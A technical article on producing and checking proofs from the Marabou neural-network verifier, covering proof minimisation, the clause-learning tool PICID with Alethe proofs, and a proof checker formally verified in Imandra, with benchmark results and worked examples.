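- cersyve, 12 queries about networks that serve as safety certificates for control systems, with 65 to 198 ReLU neurons.
- CORA (here a benchmark, not the verifier), 189 queries about a classifier of handwritten digits with seven layers of 250 neurons. Each query asks whether small changes to an image can produce one particular wrong digit.
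- MaxLeaky, 177 queries about a new network that classifies wines by their chemical composition. Besides ReLUs it has maxpool neurons, which output the largest of several values, and LeakyReLU neurons, which let through a small fraction of a negative input.
- Robotics, 2,340 queries about obstacle-avoidance controllers with only 32 hidden neurons.
- safeNLP, 1,080 queries about sentence classifiers with 128 hidden neurons.

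The benchmarks tested include every competition benchmark on which the proof-producing version of Marabou scales reasonably well, so the results don't cover the large networks that the fastest verifiers handle.

The next table gives the average number of vectors per proof, counting both leaves and lemmas. Each average covers only the UNSAT queries that every configuration solved.

| Benchmark | Original proof | Dependency analysis | With greedy removal | With global removal |
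|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 302,021 | 59,231 | 52,890 | 53,145 |
| cersyve | 163,592 | 60,765 | 51,284 | 51,493 |
| CORA | 49,202 | 15,200 | 8,820 | 11,550 |
| MaxLeaky | 55,343 | 42,225 | 34,853 | 34,847 |
| Robotics | 25,550 | 11,982 | 8,017 | 8,027 |
| safeNLP | 55,067 | 17,136 | 10,119 | 10,063 |

Greedy removal reduced the ACAS Xu proofs by more than 82%. If the program also stores the zeros, the average proof shrinks from almost 1.5 gigabytes to about 256 megabytes. Since the method never removes a leaf, lemmas must have made up at least 82% of the vectors in the original proofs.

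Dependency analysis accounts for most of the vectors removed, from 64% on MaxLeaky to 97% on ACAS Xu. Greedy removal adds little on ACAS Xu, but on CORA and safeNLP it removes about two fifths of the vectors that remain after the analysis. The global version does about as well as the greedy one, except on CORA, where it leaves almost a third more vectors. Counting indirect dependencies therefore brought no clear benefit in these tests.

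MaxLeaky proofs shrank by just 37%. The paper doesn't explain why. Perhaps leaves make up a larger share of these proofs, but the published figures don't include separate counts of leaves and lemmas.

In the table below, the first three columns of numbers give the change in average verification time compared with the original version, and the last two give the average time to check a proof.

| Benchmark | Dependency analysis | With greedy removal | With global removal | Checking, original | Checking, greedy |
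|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | +12.8% | +10.7% | +8.4% | 66.4 s | 7.8 s |
| cersyve | +11.4% | +6.9% | +20.2% | 13.8 s | 2.6 s |
| CORA | −1.2% | +23.9% | +10.0% | 1,633 s | 266 s |
| MaxLeaky | −3.0% | −1.9% | −1.4% | 2.7 s | 1.9 s |
| Robotics | +3.6% | +5.4% | +7.3% | 0.32 s | 0.11 s |
| safeNLP | +0.3% | +1.7% | +8.1% | 5.9 s | 1.0 s |

The abstract gives the extra verification time as 7% to 20%. This range matches the global version except for MaxLeaky, which ran slightly faster than before. For the greedy version, the change in verification time ranges from −1.9% to +23.9%.

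Small differences in these times mean little. Isac and colleagues also ran a version that kept the extra records about each bound but removed nothing. Its proofs had as many vectors as the original ones, yet checking them took 30% less time on ACAS Xu and 32% more on safeNLP. Greedy removal cuts the ACAS Xu checking time by 83% compared with this version and by 88% compared with the original. The cersyve averages for proofs come from only five UNSAT queries.

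Checking time often fell proportionally more than the number of vectors. Isac and colleagues suspect that the remaining lemmas tend to have more zeros, which makes them quicker to check.

How much time the method saves overall depends on the benchmark. On CORA, verifying and checking a query took 2,911 seconds on average with the original version, 1,849 with greedy removal, and 1,719 with dependency analysis alone, so greedy removal produced the smallest proofs but not the shortest total time. On ACAS Xu, the time saved in checking barely exceeded the time added to verification, and the total for all the compared queries fell by only about 4%. But the extra work happens only once, and the smaller proof saves time whenever it is checked again.

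Memory is where ACAS Xu gains most. The limits were 16 gigabytes and five hours per query:

| Configuration | SAT | UNSAT | Out of time | Out of memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 41 | 82 | 0 | 57 |
| Dependency analysis | 44 | 107 | 29 | 0 |
| With greedy removal | 44 | 104 | 21 | 11 |
| With global removal | 44 | 96 | 20 | 20 |

With dependency analysis, none of the 180 queries ran out of memory, compared with 57 before. The number of solved queries rose by 28 (25 UNSAT and 3 SAT), and the number that reached the time limit rose by 29. The 107 UNSAT results are close to the 113 from the 2022 experiment.

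Adding greedy or global removal brought back some of the memory failures, even though both produce smaller finished proofs. The paper doesn't explain why. The averages in the earlier tables don't explain it either, because they leave out every query that at least one configuration failed to solve, and memory matters most on those queries.

Greedy removal helped less on the other benchmarks. On CORA, it raised the number of solved UNSAT queries from 107 to 122, mainly because checking took less of the five hours. On safeNLP, with a two-gigabyte memory limit, it raised the number from 196 to 219, but 208 queries still ran out of memory. On MaxLeaky, the number fell from 163 to 162, and memory failures rose from one to three. Isac and colleagues attribute this to the extra records kept for each lemma, which outweighed the modest reduction in proof size.

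## Picid: turning a certificate into a rule that prunes other branches

A branch often contains more splits than its refutation needs. Isac and colleagues traced refutations back through their lemmas to find lemmas to delete. PICID, which the same group built on top of Marabou, continues the trace to the splits. If a refutation relies on only three of the twenty phases that the verifier has fixed, no counterexample can have those three phases together. The verifier can prune every other branch that combines them.

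### Learning from a conflict

This technique comes from SAT solvers, which work on formulas made of clauses. A clause is a list of alternatives, at least one of which must hold, such as "not A, or not C, or D". If all the alternatives but one are false, the last must be true, so the solver sets its variable accordingly. This is called unit propagation. When no clause forces another value, the solver picks a variable and guesses its value, which is called a decision.

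Suppose a formula contains the clauses "not A, or not C, or D" and "not A, or not C, or not D". The solver sets A to true, then B, then C. The first clause now forces D to be true and the second forces it to be false, which is a conflict. A simple search would change C to false and continue. Later, after changing B to false, it could set C to true again and reach the same conflict.

Conflict-driven clause learning, or CDCL, first works out which decisions caused the conflict. Combining the two clauses, a step called resolution, removes D and leaves "not A, or not C", which doesn't mention B. This new clause follows from the original formula, so adding it never excludes a solution. The solver adds it and goes back to the point where A was the only decision, where the clause forces C to be false.

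A verifier that uses CDCL gives each ReLU neuron a variable that is true if the neuron is active and false if it is inactive. The SAT solver then chooses the splits. But at the start it has only trivial clauses, each requiring a neuron to be either active or inactive. The rest of the query is in the linear constraints, which the SAT solver can't process. So the useful clauses have to come from the linear solver, which supplies a conflict clause whenever it refutes a branch.

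Shorter clauses prune more. Suppose we take the two-neuron network that Isac and colleagues used in 2022 and add ten neurons that have nothing to do with the contradiction. The verifier makes neuron 1 active, fixes the phases of the ten extra neurons, makes neuron 2 active and finds the branch empty. A clause that lists all twelve splits excludes one of the 4,096 combinations of phases. The clause "neurons 1 and 2 are not both active" excludes 1,024 of them, and "neuron 2 is not active" excludes 2,048.

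### Finding the phases a certificate uses

In Marabou's current encoding, the active phase adds the bounds $b \ge 0$ and $a \le 0$, where $a = f - b$, and the inactive phase adds $b \le 0$ and $f \le 0$. A positive coefficient in the combined expression calls for an upper bound, and a negative one for a lower bound. If no lemmas are involved, a phase can matter to the refutation only in these cases:

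- The neuron is active, and the coefficient of $b$ is negative or the coefficient of $a$ is positive.
- The neuron is inactive, and the coefficient of $b$ or $f$ is positive.

PICID collects the phases that matter, and the conflict clause requires at least one of them to be different.

For the branch where both neurons are active, the clause depends on which of the two certificates is used. In the 2022 encoding, $(-2, 1, 0, -2, 0)$ uses the row $b_1 = f_1$, which exists only if neuron 1 is active, and the bound $b_2 \ge 0$, which requires neuron 2 to be active, so its clause is "not both active". The other certificate, $(0, 1, 0, 0, 1)$, uses the row $b_2 = f_2$ but nothing that depends on the phase of neuron 1, so it gives the stronger clause "neuron 2 is not active". With the first clause, the SAT solver goes back to the split on neuron 1 and makes neuron 2 inactive there. With the second,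 it goes back to the root and makes neuron 2 inactive for the rest of the search.

The current encoding gets the stronger clause from the first certificate too, because the rewritten vector no longer needs neuron 1 to be active.

Rounding can add an unnecessary neuron to a learned clause. If neuron 1 is inactive in some branch and a rounding error leaves a term of $0.000001\,b_1$ in the combined expression, the refutation formally uses $b_1 \le 0$, so neuron 1 enters the clause. Replacing that bound with the original $b_1 \le 5$ would raise the expression's largest value by only 0.000005, and the refutation would nearly always still hold. An earlier version of PICID's method had a separate step for shrinking learned clauses.

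### Phases and bounds that come from lemmas

Marabou may also derive a phase through a lemma, without any split. The three-neuron query from the work on proof minimisation contains an example. Its refutation gives the expression

$$-f_1 + b_3 - 2f_2 - 4f_3 + 2y,$$

in which $b_3$ is the only neuron variable with a positive coefficient. The refutation therefore needs neuron 3 to be inactive, and the clause is "neuron 3 is active". Neuron 2 is also inactive at this point, but the clause doesn't mention it, because the refutation uses only bounds on $f_2$ that hold in either phase.

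A lemma had fixed neuron 3 as inactive, so the SAT solver gets the reason from Marabou. The lemma's vector doesn't depend on any phase, so the reason is the single-literal clause "neuron 3 is inactive". Resolving the two clauses gives the empty clause, which has no literals and so can never hold. The query is therefore UNSAT without any splits.

Other lemmas tighten a bound without fixing a phase, for example by lowering the upper bound of $f_1$ from 5 to 3. The SAT solver has no variable for such a bound. PICID therefore goes through the lemma's vector, adds the phases it uses to the clause, and does the same for any earlier lemmas the lemma depends on. As in the dependency analysis, numbering the lemmas in order prevents the trace from looping.

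### Why the clause holds in the whole search

Let $C$ be the set of phases that PICID collected. In any other branch that contains all of $C$, the weighted sums still hold, as do the bounds from the query and the bounds that the phases in $C$ impose. The first lemma in the trace relies only on these facts, and each later lemma relies only on them and on earlier lemmas, so every lemma's bound holds for every input in the new branch. All the bounds in the original refutation are therefore valid there, and the same vector refutes the new branch. Any further splits in the new branch only tighten bounds, which can't raise the largest value of the combined expression.

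The clause therefore follows from the whole query, so the SAT solver can keep it after leaving the branch it came from. But it may not hold for a different query, because the refutation that produced it may have used the original query's violation or input range.

Clause learning doesn't remove the exponential worst case. In the family of networks with $n$ pairs of identical neurons, the triangle relaxation has a solution unless the branch fixes the phase of at least one neuron in every pair. Every conflict clause from that relaxation must therefore include a neuron from every pair. There are $2^n$ combinations in which the two neurons of each pair share a phase, and each such clause excludes at most one of them, so the verifier still has to refute at least $2^n$ branches. Clause learning helps when contradictions involve few neurons.

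### Other ways to find a clause

A verifier can learn clauses without certificates. The method that takes the least computation is to put every split in the clause, but this excludes only the branch just refuted, which a depth-first search wouldn't return to anyway.

A verifier can instead solve more linear programs after it finds an empty branch. Rüdiger Ehlers's verifier Planet, published in 2017, connected a SAT solver to a linear programming solver and did this using a method from Chinneck and Dravnieks, which looks for a smaller set of phases that already contradict each other. This can give short clauses, but the verifier has to solve the extra programs each time.

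*DeepCDCL* (2024) moves this work to separate threads. Its solver threads search for counterexamples and put each refuted path into a shared pool. Analyser threads take paths from the pool, look for conflict clauses and store them in a second pool. The solvers fetch new clauses from this second pool at the start of each round. The search doesn't have to wait for the analysis, but a clause may arrive after the solvers have searched some of the branches it would have pruned.

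*A DPLL(T) Framework for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer, 2023) describes NeuralSAT, whose search uses DPLL(T). In this scheme, SMT solvers divide work between a SAT solver and a solver for a particular theory, such as linear arithmetic. NeuralSAT's theory solver encloses the neurons' possible values in a simpler shape, while its SAT solver learns clauses and periodically restarts. PICID's developers write that earlier verifiers with this kind of search either learned naive clauses or called a solver again to shorten them. PICID needs no second call because Marabou has already computed the Farkas vectors for the proof.

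The resulting clause isn't necessarily the shortest, since another vector may need fewer phases. In an earlier experiment on the 2,340 robotics queries, of which 214 were UNSAT, the group compared three sources of clauses: all the phases in the branch, Marabou's certificates, and irreducible infeasible subsystems from Gurobi. Every configuration solved every query. Certificates brought the largest gain on the UNSAT queries, even though an irreducible subsystem contains no unnecessary constraints.

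### What CaDiCaL and Marabou each do

PICID uses CaDiCaL, a widely used open-source SAT solver that can record its own proofs. CaDiCaL makes decisions, applies unit propagation and backtracks after conflicts, while Marabou handles the linear constraints and tightens bounds. IPASIR-UP, a standard interface between SAT solvers and outside code, connects the two programs.

Whenever CaDiCaL fixes a phase, it notifies Marabou, which adds the corresponding bounds. If Marabou can then derive another neuron's phase, it sends that phase back to CaDiCaL. CaDiCaL can also query Marabou for the reason behind a phase or for the next neuron to split on. When CaDiCaL goes back to an earlier decision, Marabou must restore its bounds and records to their state at that point.

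Marabou can end the search before CaDiCaL has fixed every phase if it finds values that satisfy the query and all the true ReLU constraints. This is safe because every learned clause follows from the query, so a real counterexample satisfies them all. If a user has added clauses about the phases, for instance to restrict the search to inputs that activate a certain group of neurons, Marabou must first check the values against those clauses.

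### One proof for the arithmetic and the logic

PICID writes its proofs in Alethe, a standard format for SMT proofs, and a separate program called Carcara checks them. The previous proof-producing version of Marabou used its own format and checker. According to its developers, PICID is the first neural network verifier to produce proofs in a standard SMT format.

In Alethe, a Farkas certificate becomes a step with the rule *la_generic*. The step lists linear constraints and a multiplier for each, and concludes that they can't all hold. For the shorter certificate of the two-neuron network, in the current encoding, the entries are:

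| Constraint | Multiplier |
|---|---|
| row 2: $-b_2 - 2f_1 = 0$ | 1 |
| row 5: $f_2 - b_2 - a_2 = 0$ | −1 |
| $f_1 \ge 0$ | 2 |
| $f_2 \ge 0.25$ | 1 |
| $a_2 \le 0$ | 1 |

The two rows combine to $-2f_1 - f_2 + a_2 = 0$. The three bounds cancel the remaining variables, which leaves $0 \le -0.25$.

The variables have to cancel exactly, but Marabou computes its vectors in floating point. Since every floating-point number is an exact fraction, PICID can use the vector unchanged, compute the coefficients $c_i$ without rounding, and use them as multipliers for the bounds. If rounding has left a small term in $b_2$, PICID adds an entry to the step with a bound on $b_2$ and a tiny multiplier. This is the same correction as in the bounded form of Farkas' lemma, but written out so that a general-purpose checker can verify it.

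The step's conclusion, written as a clause, is that at least one of the five constraints fails. The query guarantees the first four, so resolution removes them and leaves "$a_2 \le 0$ fails". The ReLU constraint makes $a_2 \le 0$ whenever $b_2 \ge 0$, so $b_2 \ge 0$ fails too. Neuron 2 therefore isn't active, and these steps give the conflict clause its own proof.

CaDiCaL records its part of the reasoning in another format, LRAT, which lists each learned clause and the numbers of the earlier clauses that imply it. PICID merges this record with the proofs of the conflict clauses into a single Alethe proof that ends in the empty clause. In the two-neuron query, the empty clause comes from resolving "neuron 2 is not active" with "neuron 2 is active", which follows from the contradictory bounds on $f_2$.

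This format avoids some of the error-prone bookkeeping needed to check a proof tree. Each arithmetic step lists every bound it uses, so Carcara doesn't have to track which bounds hold in which branch. If the proof leaves out one branch of a split, the remaining clauses won't resolve to the empty clause. Each clause also has to be proved only once, however many branches it prunes.

If a vector fails PICID's test for a contradiction, PICID writes the step as a hole, giving its conclusion without justification. Carcara then checks the other steps and, if they are correct, reports the proof as "holey".

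### Speed on four benchmarks

PICID's developers compared it with a version of Marabou that also writes Alethe proofs but has no clause learning. They used 180 ACAS Xu queries, 20 cersyve queries, 1,080 safeNLP queries and 540 queries from MNIST_FC, a benchmark of digit classifiers with 512 or 1,024 neurons. Each original MNIST_FC query checks whether the network can choose any of nine wrong digits. PICID doesn't yet support such "or" conditions, so they split each query into nine, and an image counts as safe only if all nine parts are UNSAT.

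Verification had a time limit of 90 minutes on ACAS Xu and MNIST_FC and 30 minutes on the other benchmarks. PICID has a parallel mode, which ran on 16 cores. Each cell below gives the results for Marabou with Alethe proofs, PICID and parallel PICID, in that order. The average times cover only UNSAT queries that every compared tool solved.

| Benchmark | UNSAT queries solved | Seconds to verify | Seconds to check |
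|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 82, 95, 110 | 522, 226, 128 | 395, 114, 288 |
| cersyve | 7, 8, 10 | 174, 64, 30 | 103, 27, 27 |
| safeNLP | 202, 246, 263 | 94, 19, 9 | 62, 10, 15 |
| MNIST_FC | 165, 209, 215 | 343, 75, 50 | 8.4, 2.9, 7.9 |

On these shared queries, PICID was between 2.3 and 5 times as fast as Marabou. The proofs also took much less time to check.

The results for SAT queries were mixed. On MNIST_FC, PICID found 25 counterexamples, compared with 36 for Marabou, and took about 1.5 times as long on the queries both solved. Learned clauses are less useful when a counterexample exists, because the verifier can stop at the first one it finds instead of ruling out the whole search space.

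Using sixteen cores reduced the average verification time by a surprisingly small further factor of 1.5 to 2.2. The parallel mode gives each worker part of the query, and the workers don't share the clauses they learn, so several may derive the same clause. The combined proof then contains each derivation, which probably explains why parallel proofs usually take longer to check. On ACAS Xu, the checker ran out of time or memory on 11 of the 110 parallel proofs.

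Earlier results, in the February 2026 version of the paper, give some idea of how much the numbers can vary. Marabou, PICID and parallel PICID solved 84, 98 and 109 UNSAT queries on ACAS Xu, close to the later figures. On MNIST_FC they solved 166, 212 and 200, so parallel PICID did worse than single-core PICID, whereas in the later results it did slightly better.

### How much of the speed-up comes from clause learning

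The comparison can't settle this, because PICID changes several things at once. It replaces Marabou's search with CaDiCaL's, which uses different rules for choosing splits and backtracking. The published table has no configuration that uses CaDiCaL's search with only trivial clauses.

Part of the speedup also comes from PICID having less proof to write. Producing Alethe proofs slowed Marabou by 18% on MNIST_FC and by about two thirds on cersyve. PICID was still 1.6 to 3.9 times as fast as Marabou with Marabou's native proof format, which avoids this cost. PICID wrote Alethe proofs in that comparison, so these figures are a conservative estimate of the speedup from the new search.

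The earlier robotics experiment separates the causes a little better. UNSAT queries ran much faster than in Marabou without CDCL even when the clauses listed the whole branch and so excluded almost nothing. But all the CDCL configurations also used two other techniques from SAT solvers, splitting preferentially on variables that appear often in recent clauses and occasionally restarting the search from the root while keeping the clauses. Much of the improvement over Marabou must have come from these techniques, or from CaDiCaL combining long clauses into shorter ones. The further gain from certificate-based clauses is better evidence for PICID's central idea, since the search was otherwise the same.

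The drop in checking time suggests that PICID refutes fewer branches rather than just processing them faster. On safeNLP, for example, checking became almost six times as fast. But a better choice of splits would also produce smaller proofs, so the drop doesn't isolate the effect of clause learning either.

Faster bounds may matter more than either. On ACAS Xu, NeuralSAT solved 135 UNSAT queries and averaged 49 seconds on the shared ones. PICID's developers say their tool is slower because it lacks symbolic bounding methods, which are hard to support with detailed proofs.

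### The proofs that failed

Nearly all of PICID's proofs passed the check, but several for cersyve queries failed. On one cersyve query, PICID wrongly returned UNSAT, possibly because of numerical errors, while Marabou found a counterexample. The holes in PICID's proof marked the parts of the search space where the solver had gone wrong.

In the 2022 experiment, every branch with a rejected certificate was empty, so those failures were false alarms. Here, a missing certificate coincided with a real mistake. Without the proof, PICID's answer would have looked like any other UNSAT. Users can use missing certificates to identify which branches to give to an exact solver or search again for counterexamples, though a missing certificate doesn't prove that an answer is wrong.

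Carcara rejected PICID's proofs for two other cersyve queries, which PICID had solved as UNSAT and Marabou hadn't solved. PICID's own test had missed these errors, which is a good reason to run a separate checker even when the verifier tests its certificates.

The February 2026 version of the paper claimed that over 99.9% of the proofs were valid, but its table showed 510 valid proofs among the 514 checked for PICID on a single core, or 99.2%. The later version claims more than 99%, which agrees with its table, where 500 of 504 proofs were valid, two had holes and two were invalid.

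These percentages exclude UNSAT answers that came from preprocessing, which produces no proof. On a single core, PICID gave 558 UNSAT answers, 54 of them from preprocessing. When those 54 are included, just under 90% of its UNSAT answers had a complete proof that Carcara accepted.

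## The Imandra checker: proving the checker correct

The proof checker that Isac and colleagues wrote in 2022 is a C++ program that computes in floating point, like the verifier whose proofs it checks. At each leaf, it works out the largest value of a combined expression and tests whether that value is negative. Rounding can change the sign. Take the sum

$$10^{16} + 1 - 10^{16} - 0.5 = 0.5.$$

A standard double-precision number holds about 16 significant digits. A computer that adds from left to right therefore rounds $10^{16} + 1$ down to $10^{16}$ and gets −0.5. A checker that did this would accept a contradiction where there is none. Real queries rarely contain such large numbers, but the checker may also have ordinary bugs, such as failing to restore a bound when it leaves a branch.

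One way to establish that the checker is correct is to prove mathematically that its code can't accept a false proof, and to have a theorem prover confirm every step. Using a second checker to check the first would leave open whether the second is correct. A checker is small enough to be proved correct, but according to *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra*, doing this for a whole verifier would be close to infeasible, because a mature verifier is a complex library that runs on several platforms.

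### A program and its proof in one language

Imandra is both a programming language, close to a subset of OCaml, and a theorem prover. *CheckINN* (Desmartin, Komendantskaya and colleagues, 2022) explains that Imandra was originally intended to verify and simulate financial infrastructure, and presents a library for modelling neural networks in it. Imandra's main advantage for a checker is that users can prove theorems about the same function they run. If they instead proved a theorem about a separate model of the program, the model and the program might differ.

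Imandra also computes exactly, using Zarith, an OCaml library for integers and fractions of any length (Desmartin, Isac and colleagues, 2023, *Towards a Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification*). The checker only adds, multiplies and compares fractions, so it never rounds. For the sum above, it gets 0.5 and rejects the leaf.

Proving the checker correct took longer than writing it. In 2023 the checker worked, but its developers had proved only some basic linear algebra facts about it. *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (Desmartin, Isac and colleagues, 2024) presents the next version, called Imarabou, with a proof of the part that uses Farkas' lemma and separate proofs of several other properties. The 2025 version has a single theorem about the whole checking function.

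In Imandra, a proof tree is either a leaf, which holds a list of numbers, or a node, which holds a split and exactly two smaller trees. A proof that leaves out one branch of a split can't even be written down in this form. For the two-neuron query that Isac and colleagues used in 2022, the shorter proof becomes

$$\text{Node}\big(\text{neuron 2}, \; \text{Leaf}\,(0, 0, 1, 0, 0), \; \text{Leaf}\,(0, 1, 0, 0, -1)\big).$$

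Rows 4 and 5 now define $a_1 = f_1 - b_1$ and $a_2 = f_2 - b_2$. In the first leaf, neuron 2 is inactive. The 2022 format recorded only the name $f_2$ for this leaf, but in Imandra every leaf must have a vector. The vector here selects row 3, $f_2 - y$, which is at most $0 - 0.25 = -0.25$. In the second leaf, neuron 2 is active, and the vector gives $-2f_1 - f_2 + a_2$, which is also at most $-0.25$.

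### What the theorem states

A query consists of a matrix $A$, lists $u$ and $l$ of upper and lower bounds, and a list $C$ of ReLU constraints. A vector $s$ is a solution if $As = 0$, $l \le s \le u$, and $s_f = \max(s_b, 0)$ for every ReLU in $C$ with input $b$ and output $f$. For every proof tree $T$, the soundness theorem is

$$\text{check\_tree}(A, u, l, C, T) = \text{true} \;\;\Longrightarrow\;\; \text{no } s \text{ is a solution of } (A, u, l, C).$$

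The theorem is that if the checker accepts a tree and the lists have matching lengths, the query is UNSAT. The program tests the lengths before it starts checking the tree.

The theorem applies only when the checker accepts a proof. A program that rejected every proof would also satisfy the theorem, so one has to run the checker to find out whether it accepts valid proofs.

### Farkas' lemma for polynomials

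The prover's automation works best with functions that process a list one element at a time. The 2025 version therefore restates the lemma for linear polynomials, each of which is a list containing a constant and one coefficient per variable. (Proofs of the matrix form already existed in another prover, but they rely on a large library about matrices.) The system consists of polynomials that must equal zero and polynomials that must not be negative:

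$$p_1(x) = 0, \;\dots,\; p_K(x) = 0, \qquad q_1(x) \ge 0, \;\dots,\; q_M(x) \ge 0.$$

Suppose there are numbers $c_i$ of either sign and numbers $d_j \ge 0$ for which all the variables cancel in

$$\sum_i c_i\, p_i(x) + \sum_j d_j\, q_j(x)$$

and only a negative constant remains. Then the system has no solution. Imandra's proof has two steps: a valid certificate always evaluates to a negative number, and at a solution it would evaluate to at least zero. With all the auxiliary lemmas, it takes nearly 200 lines. The developers did not prove the other half of Farkas' lemma in Imandra, because soundness doesn't need it.

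Marabou produces a vector $w$ with one entry per row of $A$, so the checker has to convert it. Each row becomes a polynomial $p_i$ with multiplier $w_i$, and each bound becomes a polynomial $u_i - x_i$ or $x_i - l_i$. As in the bounded form of the lemma, the multipliers on the bounds follow from $w$, and once the variables cancel, only the largest value of the combined expression remains.

In the two-neuron example, the leaf where neuron 1 is inactive has a vector that multiplies row 1 by −1. With the bounds $x_1 \ge 2$, $x_2 \le 1$ and $b_1 \le 0$, the certificate is

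$$(-x_1 + x_2 + b_1) + (x_1 - 2) + (1 - x_2) + (0 - b_1) = -1.$$

Desmartin and colleagues proved on paper in 2024 that this conversion turns every valid vector into a valid polynomial certificate. The checker's soundness doesn't depend on that proof, because the checker tests the converted certificate. An error in the conversion would make the checker reject valid vectors but could not make it accept invalid ones.

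Soundness requires that the polynomials represent the original matrix and bounds, so that if no $x$ satisfies the polynomial system, then no $x$ satisfies $Ax = 0$ and $l \le x \le u$. This is obvious to a reader, because each polynomial corresponds to one constraint, but it was not trivial to prove in Imandra. The program builds the polynomial for the $i$-th bound by putting a nonzero coefficient at position $i$, but it checks that a vector is within its bounds by going through the lists from the front. The developers had to connect these two ways of handling a list in the proof.

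### Splits and the whole tree

When the checker enters a branch, it calculates the new bounds itself. It sets the bounds that define the phase to 0, following Marabou's current encoding. It also sets the lower bound of $f$ to 0 in the inactive branch and the lower bound of $a = f - b$ to 0 in the active one.

The covering lemma states that every solution of the parent query is within the new bounds of at least one branch. As in the two-neuron proof, the sign of $b$ determines which branch a solution belongs to. The Imandra proof goes through the positions in the list one kind at a time and requires $b$, $f$ and $a$ to be at three different positions.

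The new values replace the old ones even if the old ones were tighter. In the inactive leaf of the two-neuron proof, $f_2 \ge 0.25$ becomes $f_2 \ge 0$, so the direct contradiction with $f_2 \le 0$ disappears. This is safe because looser bounds never exclude a solution. The leaf's vector still gives a contradiction using $y \ge 0.25$.

The covering lemma holds only if the query contains the ReLU being split. Otherwise a proof could pair the input of one neuron with the output of another and leave part of the search space uncovered. The checker therefore confirms that the ReLU in each such split appears in $C$. It also accepts splits on a single variable, with $x_i \le k$ in one branch and $x_i \ge k$ in the other, which cover every value of $x_i$.

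The final step is an induction over the tree, which uses Farkas' lemma at the leaves and the covering lemma at the splits. Imandra derives the induction scheme from the checking function's recursive calls. The developers still had to prove that the lists' lengths continue to match from one node to the next.

Proofs on paper have no such safeguard. The published covering lemma misprints the upper bound of $b$ as 0 in the active branch, which would exclude every input that makes the neuron's value positive. The code has the correct bounds. The conference slides for *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra* contain a similar error in a small example, where one leaf has the vector $(0, 0, 1, -2, 0)$. With the bounds on the slides, the combined expression can reach 10, so the checker would reject the vector. Moving the −2 to the last place lowers the maximum to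 −2 and makes the vector valid.

### Speed on two benchmarks

The 2025 evaluation used two sets of queries about small networks. The first set, coav, is about a network that predicts whether two vehicles on curved paths will collide. The second is about a robot's navigation controller. The developers chose these sets because they contain many UNSAT queries that Marabou can solve quickly. Marabou produced no proof when preprocessing alone settled a query, and the evaluation excluded proofs of five megabytes or more.

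| | coav | Robotics |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU neurons | 137 | 32 |
| Proofs produced | 293 | 213 |
| Proofs checked | 276 | 180 |
| Average time to verify (Marabou) | 5.40 s | 5.62 s |
| Average time to check (C++) | 0.003 s | 0.03 s |
| Average time to check (Imandra) | 24.64 s | 26.72 s |

Both checkers accepted all 456 proofs, so exact arithmetic didn't change any verdict or reveal an error that the C++ checker had missed. In 2023, Desmartin and colleagues had planned to look for proofs on which the two checkers disagree because of rounding. The 2025 evaluation doesn't include ACAS Xu, which would have been a more demanding test because 77 of its leaves failed the C++ check in 2022.

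Imandra took four to five times as long to check a proof as Marabou took to find it, which many users could accept for a final safety check. But Imandra was about 900 times slower than the C++ checker on the robotics proofs and several thousand times slower on coav.

The evaluation doesn't separate the time spent on exact arithmetic from other sources of running time. Exact fractions need more digits as the calculation goes on, and each operation on them takes longer than one floating-point instruction. But the verified version also stores vectors as lists, including all the zeros, and has to pass the first 99 elements to reach the hundredth. In 2023 the developers tried sparse vectors, which store only the nonzero entries in a search tree. These were faster, but the developers kept lists because they made the proofs easier.

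Other measurements suggest that exact arithmetic isn't the main cause. The 2023 version also computed exactly and used lists, but on ACAS Xu proofs it was only about 150 times slower than the C++ checker and took less than 40 minutes on every example. That version ran as compiled OCaml code exported from Imandra. In 2024, on 90 robotics proofs, the Imandra checker averaged 106 seconds and the C++ checker 0.05 seconds, a factor of about 2,100. The versions and proofs differ, so these figures don't form a trend, but the Imandra checker used exact arithmetic in every case.

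The times in the table also suggest that Imandra may spend much of the 25 seconds on work that hardly depends on the amount of arithmetic, perhaps loading the proof. The C++ checker needed ten times as long for a robotics proof as for a coav proof, while Imandra's times differed by only 8%. If Imandra were simply slower at each arithmetic step, its times should differ about as much as the C++ checker's. The developers suggest instead that Imandra's checking time grows in proportion to Marabou's solving time, and note that this needs more investigation.

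### Bound-tightening lemmas

The theorem doesn't cover proofs that depend on bound-tightening lemmas, which derive a new bound from the bend in a ReLU. For the evaluation, the developers turned off the steps in Marabou that produce these lemmas.

The 2024 version was more ambitious here. It included eight lemma rules for the current encoding, for example:

- If $a \ge t$ for some positive $t$, then $f \le 0$.
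- If $b \ge t$ for some $t \le 0$, then $a \le -t$.

Imandra proved all eight rules automatically. However, these proofs don't show that the checker applies the rules correctly. The checker must also confirm the bound that each rule starts from, and the induction must allow for bounds that change inside a node as well as at splits. In 2024 Desmartin and colleagues left proving the whole checker sound to future work. In 2025 they completed that proof for trees without lemmas. The code can handle lemmas, but *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra* describes the soundness proof for that part as the next step.

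The published checking function skips any lemmas in the tree. This is safe because the function then works with looser bounds. A vector that relies on a lemma will normally fail at its leaf, unless the contradiction has enough slack to hold without the lemma's tighter bound.

Without lemmas, Marabou has to split more often. A single lemma refutes the two-neuron query with no split, whereas the proof that Imandra can certify needs one split and two vectors. The developers call lemmas key to scaling up but don't report how long Marabou would have taken with them on, so the slowdown on these benchmarks is unknown. It could be large on ACAS Xu, where lemmas made up most of the original proofs. The theorem still doesn't cover proofs with unneeded lemmas removed, because they keep the lemmas they need. It doesn't cover PICID's proofs either, because they have another format and go to a different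 checker, Carcara.

Functions made of linear pieces, such as maxpool, should be fairly easy to add. Curved activation functions are harder, because verifiers handle them with relaxations that Marabou doesn't produce proofs for.

### What one still has to trust

A successful check establishes that the constraints given by a matrix, two lists of bounds and a list of ReLUs have no common solution. Whether this means a real network is safe depends on the rest of the trusted base.

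Some program has to translate the network file and the property into that query. If it reads a weight incorrectly or reverses an inequality in the property, the checker may correctly certify the wrong query. The slides list this problem as future work and plan to address it by writing specifications in Vehicle, a language for stating properties of neural networks, and translating them into queries using a compiler with its own proof.

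The theorem also assumes that all the bounds at the root are correct, including those that Marabou calculates for the hidden neurons by passing the input range through the network. Like the 2022 checker, the Imandra checker can't detect a false bound or any other preprocessing mistake.

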